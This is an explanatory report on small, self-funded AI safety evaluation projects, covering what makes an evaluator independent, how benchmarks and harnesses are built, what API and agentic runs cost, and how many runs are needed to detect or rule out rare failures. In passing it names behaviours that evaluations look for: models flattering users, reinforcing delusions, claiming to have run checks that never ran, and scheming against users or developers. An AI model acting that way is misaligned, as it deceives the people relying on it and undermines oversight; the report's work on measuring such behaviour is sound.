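# Independent, Self-Funded AI Safety Evaluation Projects: Costs, Limits and What They Leave Behind

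## What these projects are and how they work

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a fixed procedure and a way of scoring the answers. AI developers evaluate their own models, and a small number of outside organisations evaluate them too. Some individuals and small teams also use their own money or a very small grant to evaluate frontier models, which are the most capable models available at a given time.

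*Frontier LLM reliability panels*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where small projects look for donors, describes one such independent project. One person wrote tests for eight ways in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) fail at everyday knowledge work, such as presenting stale facts as current or claiming to have run a check that never ran. The same person ran the tests on five frontier models, collected 1,190 graded records and paid for all of it, and now wants $11,100 to continue for six months.

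An evaluation project is independent when the developers whose models it tests do not own it, pay for its results or decide what it publishes. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, similarly says that evaluators must not be owned or governed by a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that evaluators cannot just declare themselves independent, because the test is whether a reasonable outsider would believe it. A project is self-funded when the people who run it, rather than a grant-maker, client or employer, pay most of its running costs.

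A project can be independent or self-funded without being both. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, a charity that is building an open safety benchmark, is independent because it refuses money from the developers it tests. It is not self-funded, since it relies on donations (about $1,900 in a year) and has applied to two grant funds. An engineer at an AI company who tested the company's model in the evenings, on a private credit card, would be self-funded but not independent. The operator of the reliability panels has considered the possibility of being hired by an AI company during the grant, and would return the unspent money if that happened.

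### The other outside evaluators

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). The better-known outside evaluators fall at different points on it.

METR is a nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do without human help. Beth Barnes founded it alone in 2022 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*), and it now has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against their users or developers, also began under a nonprofit sponsor, but it announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Vals AI, a for-profit start-up of roughly 30 people,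 builds benchmarks from industry-specific tasks, and Artificial Analysis, also a company, publishes comparisons of models. Among university groups, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues audited how chatbots respond to users who drift into delusion (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and ten members, including the European Union, coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

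Many of these organisations depend on an agreement with the developer. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a California legislator pointed out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Those contracts can be restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes terms under which OpenAI selects which of its staff Apollo's assessors may speak to. A self-funded tester needs only an ordinary customer account but gets no more access than any other customer.

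There is no known count of self-funded evaluation projects. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the whole field at a few dozen organisations, a count that would not include a person working alone with a code repository. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, but that is a count of tests, not small projects. What follows therefore rests on a handful of projects that documented their own work, and these may well be better organised than the rest.

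### The work, in order

The work begins with choosing a behaviour to test, which takes judgement but very little money. Sam Paech built Spiral-Bench to test how a model treats a suggestible user over a long conversation. He then had to decide what counts as doing well. The rubric in *Spiral-Bench* lists protective actions, such as pushing back or suggesting that the user seek help, and risky ones, such as flattery, harmful advice, claims to be conscious and reinforcement of delusions. Every later step depends on that list, and more computing cannot fix a bad one.

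The next step is to write the items, which are the individual questions or scenarios. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule that people run on many models to compare them. An evaluation is the whole process around it, including the test conditions and the grading. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy drew the same distinction in a call for research proposals. Writing items takes hours. AI4Math, a Spanish-language mathematics benchmark, includes a human-written, step-by-step solution for each of its 105 problems. The operator of the reliability panels writes new items for every round and publishes a hash of each one before testing starts. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that lets anyone confirm later that nobody altered the text.

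Someone must then build the harness, the software that sends the items to a model, records the outputs and scores them. This also takes hours, many of them spent on repetitive work. A solo builder whose course project appears in BlueDot Impact's *Quaver* noticed after two benchmarks that each had needed the same routine code, and wrote a tool in which an AI agent generates that code from a plain description.

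Rideshare-Bench, one of that builder's benchmarks, shows why some harnesses are harder to build than others. It is an agentic evaluation, in which the model works through a task over many steps instead of answering one question. This requires a scaffold, the software that lets a model act over those steps, for example by using tools or running code. In Rideshare-Bench the model plays a driver in a simulated gig economy. In a simulation of 12 days, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made $1,871, when a driver could have made roughly twice as much. The model also kept driving while exhausted, at a 15% risk of an accident, which a single question about road safety would hardly have revealed.

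Significant spending starts when the harness calls the API, the paid interface through which outsiders send text to a company's model and receive its output. Companies bill API use by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Spiral-Bench runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, so testing one model takes 600 turns. A second model plays the user and a third reads the transcripts, and the person running the test needs API access to all three. The harness saves the prompts, settings, outputs and scores in an evaluation log. Paech's harness can also resume an interrupted run without repeating finished conversations.

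Testing through the API is convenient, but the results can differ from those in the ordinary chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which Paech co-authored, compared 56 conversations held through the API and the chat interface and found large differences.

A grader then scores the outputs. It can be a fixed rule, a human rater or another AI model, usually called a judge model. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run but can still be wrong. Two graders in the reliability panels passed every test case their author had prepared but misjudged real output, and their scores were overridden with human labels. The operator also reads every recorded failure, which takes hours but uses no API budget.

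Judge models cost money and can disagree with one another. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tests whether models will help to write controversial speech, had gathered 569,000 responses from 269 models when it replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Judging had taken perhaps a third of its spending. Most of the candidate replacements agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of a sample, and the project reviewed 60 disputed answers and revised some of GPT-4o's verdicts. SpeechMap reported that after it switched to Grok-4.1-fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, about 5% of all judgements changed but the overall rate of full compliance moved by only 0.14 percentage points, though one small model's score rose by more than ten percentage points. An xAI model now grades xAI's own models, which are near the top of the SpeechMap rankings. The operator of the reliability panels does not allow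 a judge model to grade models from its own vendor.

Analysis takes hours and judgement, because somebody has to decide which differences between models are real and which are noise. Publishing costs little, but it continues to take time afterwards. The reliability project releases its records and code so that anyone can recompute the figures with one command. A later check still found two published rows that no longer matched the records, and the operator corrected them with a dated note.

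When a new model comes out, most of the cycle starts again, with a new API bill. Old test items may no longer be usable, because once they are published, they or their answers can end up in a model's training data and make its score misleading. This is called contamination. A benchmark can also reach saturation, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. SpeechMap's operators raised the question of saturation when models from two companies passed 98%.

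### Tests of capability and tests of behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as solve an equation or break into a computer system. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, for instance whether it flatters or lies. A safeguard test measures whether a developer's protections, such as refusals of dangerous requests, still work when someone tries to get around them. Other projects assess companies' safety procedures and may not involve a model.

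Spiral-Bench and the reliability panels test safety-relevant behaviour, and the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation plans to test both behaviour and safeguards. SpeechMap counts a refusal as a failure, whereas most tests of safeguards count it as a success. AI4Math, which part-time paid staff helped build, and WeirdML, one person's collection of unusual machine-learning tasks, are capability benchmarks. AI Lab Watch was a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices. These last three projects are not safety evaluations of models, but their experience is relevant because shortages of people and money constrain them in much the same way.

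Training models to score well on a single benchmark may help safety in one respect and harm it in another. In the discussion under the blog post *What's the deal with evals*, a commenter who had built eight evaluations without funding, mostly out of curiosity, sorted them by what would happen if developers trained models to do well on them. One benchmark on deception separately scores how effectively a model produces disinformation and how well it resists it. The commenter thought that progress on the first score would probably harm safety and that progress on the second could help. They considered a word-puzzle test somewhat harmful because it rewards general capability, and a creative-writing test probably harmless.

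### The reasons people give

The most concrete reason for running these projects is to cover neglected subjects. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*, by the team behind AI4Math, argues that well-known benchmarks are written for English first, and that people then treat a strong result in English as a strong result everywhere. A school or clinic choosing a model needs evidence about its own language and tasks, and a small local test can supply some. Model behaviour, the subject of Spiral-Bench, is also neglected. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that most tests measure the capabilities of text models, while effects on the people who use them get much less attention.

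Developers' incentives are another reason. At a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which co-convened it, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker reported. An outsider with no stake in the product has less reason to choose a flattering test. *What's the deal with evals* objects that every new evaluation gives developers another score to improve, and that an outsider who builds one the companies would have built anyway is doing their work for them. That objection is strong for capability benchmarks, which companies have strong commercial reasons to build, but much weaker for a test of whether a chatbot feeds a user's delusions.

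People also cite speed. The operator of the reliability panels tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in the week of its release. Outside evaluators with early access see a model before its release, though the head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A self-funded project normally starts when the public gets access. By then it can't influence the decision to release, but it can still catch a problem while the developer is adjusting the product. SpeechMap reports one such case. xAI's grok-4-fast scored about 78%, when the company's models usually scored above 90%. Someone from xAI asked for a retest after the company had changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and the two versions then scored 94.1% and 97.9%. This is SpeechMap's own account, and xAI already led the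 ranking and presumably wanted to stay there.

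## What an evaluation run costs

The bill for running an evaluation comes from one multiplication and three additions:

cost = models × items × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + retries + computing

The number of runs is the number of models times items times repeats, where a run is one attempt by one model at one item. The part in parentheses is what the vendor charges for each run. Vendors set separate prices for input (the text sent to the model) and output (the text it writes), usually per million tokens, and output costs several times more.

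Running ten models on 300 items three times each takes 9,000 runs. If each run sends 1,000 tokens and gets 3,000 back, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs 0.4 cents and the output 6 cents. Each run then costs 6.4 cents, and the whole evaluation costs $576.

Those prices are round numbers for illustration. A real estimate would need the vendor's current prices, because they vary widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices from $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 and $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The same 9,000 runs would have cost about $12 at the Gemini prices and $2,160 at the Claude prices.

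### What the evaluator controls

The evaluator chooses how many models to test, how many items to include and how many times to repeat each item. Halving any of these numbers halves the main part of the bill but also weakens what the results can show. In a test made of single questions, the evaluator also controls the input, which consists of the question and any accompanying instructions.

Output is harder to control because the model determines how much it writes. Reasoning models cost more to test because they work through a problem at length before they answer, and vendors bill that work as output. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item about the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares two OpenAI models on the same seven benchmarks in 2025. The reasoning model o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while the non-reasoning model GPT-4o produced about 5.5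 million and cost $109. The bill for o1 was 25 times as large for eight times the tokens because o1 also cost more per token.

Many vendors let users lower the reasoning effort, which saves money but means testing a different configuration of the model. This may reduce accuracy less than expected, since higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

Evaluators can lower the price they pay only by choosing a cheaper model, which doesn't help if they need to test an expensive one. Prices and answer lengths differ between models, so careful budgeting means estimating each model's cost separately and adding up the results. A single average, as in the example above, is only good for a first estimate.

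Grading is the most likely of the three additions to surprise a beginner, because a judge model has to read every answer. If a judge at the same prices reads 5,000 tokens per run (the question, the answer and the scoring instructions) and writes 500, it adds 3 cents a run. This adds $270 to the $576, so grading makes up about a third of the new total, about the same share as at SpeechMap.

Evaluators pay again to retry a run when a connection drops, an answer is unreadable or the harness has a bug. Harness bugs can be costly. Kapoor and colleagues had to throw out the results of a set of runs they had paid for on a customer-service benchmark, after finding that the scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

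A question-and-answer test runs on a laptop, so its computing costs almost nothing. Some agentic tests need far more computing. In MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark, the model enters 75 machine-learning competitions and gets 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each. That comes to 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Charges for using the model bring the total for one pass through the benchmark to roughly $5,500.

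### Why agentic tests cost so much more

If the same 9,000 runs were agentic tasks, each with 1.2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, then at the same prices each run would cost $4.80 for input and $0.80 for output. That is $5.60 per run and $50,400 for the evaluation. Each run would use about 13 times as many output tokens as before and 1,200 times as many input tokens.

A model normally keeps no memory between API calls, so before each new step the scaffold has to resend the instructions, every earlier step and every tool result. A task of 40 steps might begin with 2,700 tokens of instructions, with the model writing 1,000 tokens and a tool returning 400 at each step. The first call sends 2,700 tokens, the second 4,100 and the fortieth 57,300. The calls add up to 1.2 million input tokens, although the text is less than 60,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps would nearly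 quadruple the input.

Long conversations, such as the 30 that Spiral-Bench holds with each model, have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the simulated user writes 100 tokens a turn and the tested model writes 400, a 20-turn conversation contains 10,000 tokens of text, but the tested model receives 97,000 tokens of input in total. At the example's prices, 30 such conversations cost about $16 per tested model, plus $13 for the model that plays the user, before any judging. The lengths are guesses, but at costs like these a behaviour test with real conversations can still fit a private budget.

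Caching removes much of the waste. The vendor keeps a processed copy of text it recently received and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price. In the 40-step task, only 57,300 input tokens are new and the other 1.14 million are repeats. If every repeated token were cached, the input would cost about $0.69 instead of $4.80, and the evaluation about $13,400 instead of $50,400. Output, which caching does not make cheaper, accounts for more than half of the remaining cost.

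Real savings are usually smaller. Some vendors charge extra to store the text, and the stored copy expires after a while. Some scaffolds also replace a long history with a summary, so the next call no longer begins with the same text.

The example is also at the heavy end of agentic work. OpenAI's o1-preview used about 1.7 million input tokens per competition in MLE-bench, while the runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about 115,000 tokens. Short office tasks cost less still. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in which an agent works with a company's customer records. Without any caching discount, the full set cost $4.77 on the small OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna, or less than a cent per task, and $191 on Claude Opus 5. Both totals leave out the simulated customers and the judge, so the real bills were higher. Even so, the number of steps evidently affects the price much more than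 whether a task is agentic.

### What published runs have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton-led project that runs agents through many benchmarks with one shared harness. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. One pass through the cheapest benchmark, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average across the models, while one pass through the most expensive, which has agents browse live websites, cost more than $450. Although the project was well funded, the team never ran Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models of the day, on the live-website benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

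*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a later figure of about $46,000 for 242 agent evaluations, with a median of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. Most of the runs are HAL's own, so these figures are not an independent check.

Spending more did not reliably raise scores. On the web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. Kapoor and colleagues use this comparison to show how much the scaffold matters, but the models also differed and may account for part of the ninefold cost gap.

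PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, is expensive to run. The model has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a judge model checks the work against 8,316 criteria. By Hugging Face's count, the model's work cost about $400 per paper with o1, or $8,000 for the set, and grading with the small model o3-mini added $1,320. With GPU time, the total is about $9,500 for one model and one attempt at each paper. If o1 had also done the judging, grading would have cost around $830 per paper, twice as much as the work it graded. OpenAI also released a reduced version that checks only the code, without running it. It costs about $4,200, which is still a lot for one person.

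The most detailed recent account of costs is for AutoformBench, a set of 341 tasks in which a model must write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models one attempt at each task and calculated, from token counts and public prices, that the 3,069 runs cost $125,606. The actual invoices may differ.

Unsuccessful runs made up 45% of the runs but 61.8% of the spending. A failed attempt cost about $57 on average, and a successful one about $28. An agent can stop once it finds a proof, but until then it can keep trying until it gives up or runs out of budget. The harness also normally sent a model back to work if it gave up before spending a tenth of its budget.

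Money spent on long failed attempts is useful because those failures show which tasks are beyond the model. But they also make hard tests cost more than easy ones, even when the tasks look equally long on paper, so a pilot on easy items will give too low an estimate. The best protection is a spending cap per task. Arnal and colleagues set theirs at $200, so the highest possible bill for one model was $68,200. With a $10 cap, it would have been $3,410. They also report how many tasks each model had solved at every level of spending, so an evaluator with less money can set a lower cap and still compare results with theirs at that level.

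The cost of running an evaluation depends heavily on the model tested, and published figures go out of date quickly. Inspect Evals is an open collection of more than 70 evaluations, which the UK's AI Security Institute set up with two partner organisations. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) estimated the cost of running three of them at the prices of 23 April 2025. The hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, cost $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 135 times the $9.37 it cost on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost $81 and $1.09. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are no longer a sound basis for a budget. Abbas and colleagues asked the volunteers who contributed evaluations to check their code on the full dataset where they could,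 but many limited the cost by using a random sample, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data.

Working alone, Affonso (2026) ran 51,906 trials for $1,950, though his figures by vendor add up to $1,911. His paper, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other.

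Several design choices kept the price down, above all the use of small, cheap models for most of the trials. The harness re-sent the history of the game before every round, but this added little to the cost because most games lasted only ten rounds and each round adds little text. Some of the opponents were simple fixed strategies, which cost nothing to run. A simple program read the model's choice from the option label in its answer, so there was no judge to pay for. The harness checked for a saved result before each call, so restarting after a crash didn't mean paying for the same call twice.

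The limited budget also left the study with the least data on the models that most readers care about. Frontier models cost 10 to 30 times more per trial, so Affonso ran one trial per condition on them and five on the small models. Anthropic's models made up 18% of the trials and 53% of the spending.

The following table puts the accounts side by side. The last column is simple division.

| Source | What one run is | Runs | Total | Per run |
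|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | One short game | 51,906 | $1,950 | $0.04 |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 | One office task | 555 | $191 | $0.34 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | One agentic task | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| Arnal and colleagues | One formal proof | 3,069 | $125,606 | $41 |
| PaperBench, from Hugging Face | One paper to reproduce | 20 | about $9,500 | $475 |

A run in the bottom row costs more than 10,000 times as much as one in the top row. Hugging Face concludes from the lower half of the table that "many evaluators are already priced out". That seems right for long agentic tasks, particularly when each is run several times. Eight repeats would bring HAL's bill to about $320,000. But an individual can still afford thousands of runs of short behaviour tests.

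### Why prices fall while bills rise

Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten per year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of between three and 18 per year.

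The first finding compares a model with the cheapest newer model that gets the same score, while the second follows the record holder, which changes every few months and tends to be larger and to reason for longer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more computation, so the best available result costs ten times more than before.

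Neither range is precise, and the direction of both trends is more believable than their exact size. The estimate of three to 18 rests on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. For the programming benchmark, the data are also too sparse to show that the cost of a given score fell at all.

A customer gains from the first trend and can ignore the second, because someone who wants a contract summarised can switch to a cheaper model that does it equally well. An evaluator who wants to know how the newest Claude or GPT model behaves can't switch, because a cheaper model with the same score may behave differently. If the $576 evaluation above followed the second trend and was always run on the latest record holders, after a year it would cost between about $1,700 and $10,400.

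Testing last year's model again usually costs about what it cost last year, for as long as the vendor offers it. Vendors rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of it among the proprietary models in their data. Exceptions include OpenAI's o3, whose price Kapoor and colleagues say fell by 80% after its release. The general fall in prices comes from new models that match old ones for less money.

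Evaluation does get cheaper for someone who tests for last year's level of ability instead of testing last year's models. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether ordinary cheap models can now do a worrying task that a frontier model first managed a year ago. At the rates above, the $50,400 agentic evaluation would then cost between $5,000 and $10,000. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the same two trends, Cottier says he thinks that thorough and timely testing at the frontier may take millions of dollars a year, and that new abilities become cheap, and so available to many more people, soon after they first appear. The drawback of waiting is that the ability may already be widespread by the time a small project can afford the test.

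The other way to save money is to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AutoformBench, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 of the 341 tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 181. On the tasks that all nine models solved, DeepSeek typically cost about a fifth as much as the median model. Evaluators willing to test open-weight models can therefore run fairly demanding evaluations for a small fraction of what frontier models cost.

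The price may not fall every year, however. Among the open-weight models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score on the science benchmark fell by a factor of 4.6 per year. Across all open-weight models the factor was only 1.2, and the margin of error includes no fall at all. An evaluator who wants to cover the field can't choose only the best-value models, as a customer can. Some old models became more expensive because the cheapest hosting companies stopped offering them.

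Running a model on one's own hardware also costs money. *CRM-Agent-Bench* gives no price for its self-hosted models but says they were "not zero-cost runs". A week of continuous use costs $420 at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for a high-end GPU. Renting access from a hosting company is usually simpler, but it can make the results less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues found that services that pass requests on to several hosts may supply differently compressed versions of a model under the same name, so an evaluator who chooses only by price may not be testing quite the model that the developer released.

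## What a small number of runs can show

A small project has to divide its runs among several models and behaviours. The 1,190 records of the reliability panels cover eight behaviours and five models, which makes 40 combinations. An even split would give each combination about 30 runs.

### Reading one cell

Suppose a model failed 3 of the 30 runs in one cell. The observed failure rate is 10%, but another 30 runs could easily produce one failure or five. This chance variation is sampling error. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the Wilson formula is a good way to calculate one for a small sample:

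interval = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of failures, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 failures in 30 runs, the part in square brackets is 0.164 ± 0.125 and the divisor is 1.128, so the interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. The 95% means that if many evaluators repeated the test and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In a table of 40 such intervals, about two would miss the true rate for their cell.

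A reader may conclude that the model sometimes fails in this way, and that its true failure rate is probably between 1 in 29 and 1 in 4. The result is too weak to rank the model against a similar one. If a second model failed 6 of 30 runs, its interval would be 9.5% to 37.3%, which overlaps the first. The second model would have failed twice as often, but two equally reliable models with nine failures between them would show a split at least this uneven almost half the time.

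Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. With 12 failures in 120 runs, the interval for the failure rate is still 5.8% to 16.7%.

Even a large ratio can be noise when the counts are small. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one experimental condition and 1 in 72 under the ordinary condition. The difference was not statistically significant, and *PresenceBench* presents it only as a hypothesis to test further.

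### Finding a failure and ruling one out

If a model shows some behaviour at a rate p, the chance that it does not show it in one run is 1 − p. The chance that it never does so in n runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The same expression gives an upper bound on the true failure rate when no failures appear. The bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. A higher rate is hard to believe because it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. For small rates, the bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

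| | 30 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 95% upper bound if no failures appear | about 10% | about 1% | about 0.1% |

A clean result in 30 runs is weak evidence against rare failures. A model that fails in 1% of runs would show no failures in 30 runs about three times out of four.

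Finding a failure usually takes fewer runs than ruling one out, because the search can stop at the first failure. A 1-in-100 failure has an even chance of appearing within 69 runs, and a 1-in-1,000 failure within 693. Ruling out those rates with 95% confidence takes about 300 and 3,000 clean runs. An evaluator looking for a failure can also choose the prompts most likely to cause one, and a single failure that others can reproduce proves that the model can behave that way. Ruling out a failure rate requires prompts that represent the use in question, and no number of clean runs can show that the rate is zero.

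In the earlier example, a simple question cost 6.4 cents per run and a long agentic task cost $5.60. At those prices, ruling out a 1-in-100 failure in one model would cost about $19 with questions and $1,680 with agentic tasks. For a 1-in-1,000 failure, the costs would be $192 and $16,800. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a rate that ordinary sampling budgets miss. Ruling out a failure that rare would take three million runs, which would cost $192,000 even with simple questions.

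Professional test suites have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight of them and found that seven had enough prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none had enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, which tests responses to harmful requests.

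Kaur also argues that people sometimes dismiss clean results too quickly. A result of 520 clean runs is about 14 times as likely if a model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. The strength of the evidence from a clean result therefore depends on how common the failure would be if it existed.

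Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more runs than setting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%.

### Independent and representative runs

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the outcome of one run does not help predict another. Repeats of one question and prompts written from one template usually break this assumption. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 templates, ten variations of each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 runs give about as much information as 158 independent ones. If all 300 were clean, the upper bound would be roughly 1.9% instead of 1%, though Kaur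 warns that putting the corrected number into the formula gives only an approximation.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Artificial Analysis ran the 30 mathematics problems of AIME25 ten times, but ran the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, only once. Repeating AIME25 reduces the noise in its score, but the score still depends on the same 30 problems.

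A published count can also leave unclear what was counted. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave four harmful results from 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. The interval for the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives one response, and Kaur points out that the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule does not even establish that there were zero failures.

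An expert who tries a hundred attacks, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. But one good trial can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test for a 1-in-1,000 failure. These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because the evaluator has to try the method on a model with the fault and on one without it. That takes skill more than money, so a small project may do better to improve its method than to buy thousands more runs.

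The runs must also be representative. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A low failure rate on such prompts does not show that the rate is low in ordinary use. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, which the sample of queries was not designed to capture.

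### AI4Math and the value of a second run

*AI4Math* (Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of what a small team can do with a fixed test. The team collected 105 university-level problems in Spanish through a hackathon. The problems cover seven fields, from algebra to probability, and each has one exact answer. The team ran each of six models once per condition and could not separate the top three statistically.

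*Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* reports direct costs of about $2,040, made up of $1,750 in hackathon prizes and $290 in computing, mostly API credits. The total leaves out salaries. The team estimates that three full-time people would need three to four months to repeat the work, and those 9 to 12 months of labour would cost far more than $2,040 at normal pay rates. The prizes alone came to about $17 per problem. At that price, the 3,000 different items needed to rule out a 1-in-1,000 failure would cost about $50,000.

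In a follow-up, *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025), Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues asked how many times a small team needs to repeat such a test. They gave the 105 problems to eight models in Spanish and English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran every combination three times. They reviewed all 10,080 answers by hand. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to 0.7, high enough for answers to vary noticeably. Answers from models in the GPT-4 family changed between runs on about 35% of problems, and those from xAI's Grok-4 on about 10%.

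Three runs under four conditions gave 12 single-run rankings. Ten of them put at least one pair of models in a different order from the combined result of all three runs. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, so the team adopted two runs as its default. One run and three runs gave the same conclusions about which models were significantly better.

The study probably overstates the benefit of a second run, because it judges the two-run ranking against a "correct" ranking based on all three runs. The first two runs supply two thirds of the data behind that ranking, and three runs match it perfectly by definition. A stricter test would compare the two-run ranking with new runs. The study also reports that the standard error, a measure of a score's uncertainty, fell by only 5% from one run to three. It describes this fall as roughly following the usual square-root law, but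 under that law three runs would cut the error by 42%, so the 5% figure is hard to interpret.

Repeats also leave a larger source of uncertainty untouched, which is the choice of problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, paid for their own API use and ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. They divide the uncertainty of a score into two parts:

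variance of score = (variance between problems + variance between runs ÷ number of repeats) ÷ number of problems

Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs, which was small. On average, a model either solved a problem every time or failed it every time for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. When the team treated every run as a separate problem, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking could not be distinguished.

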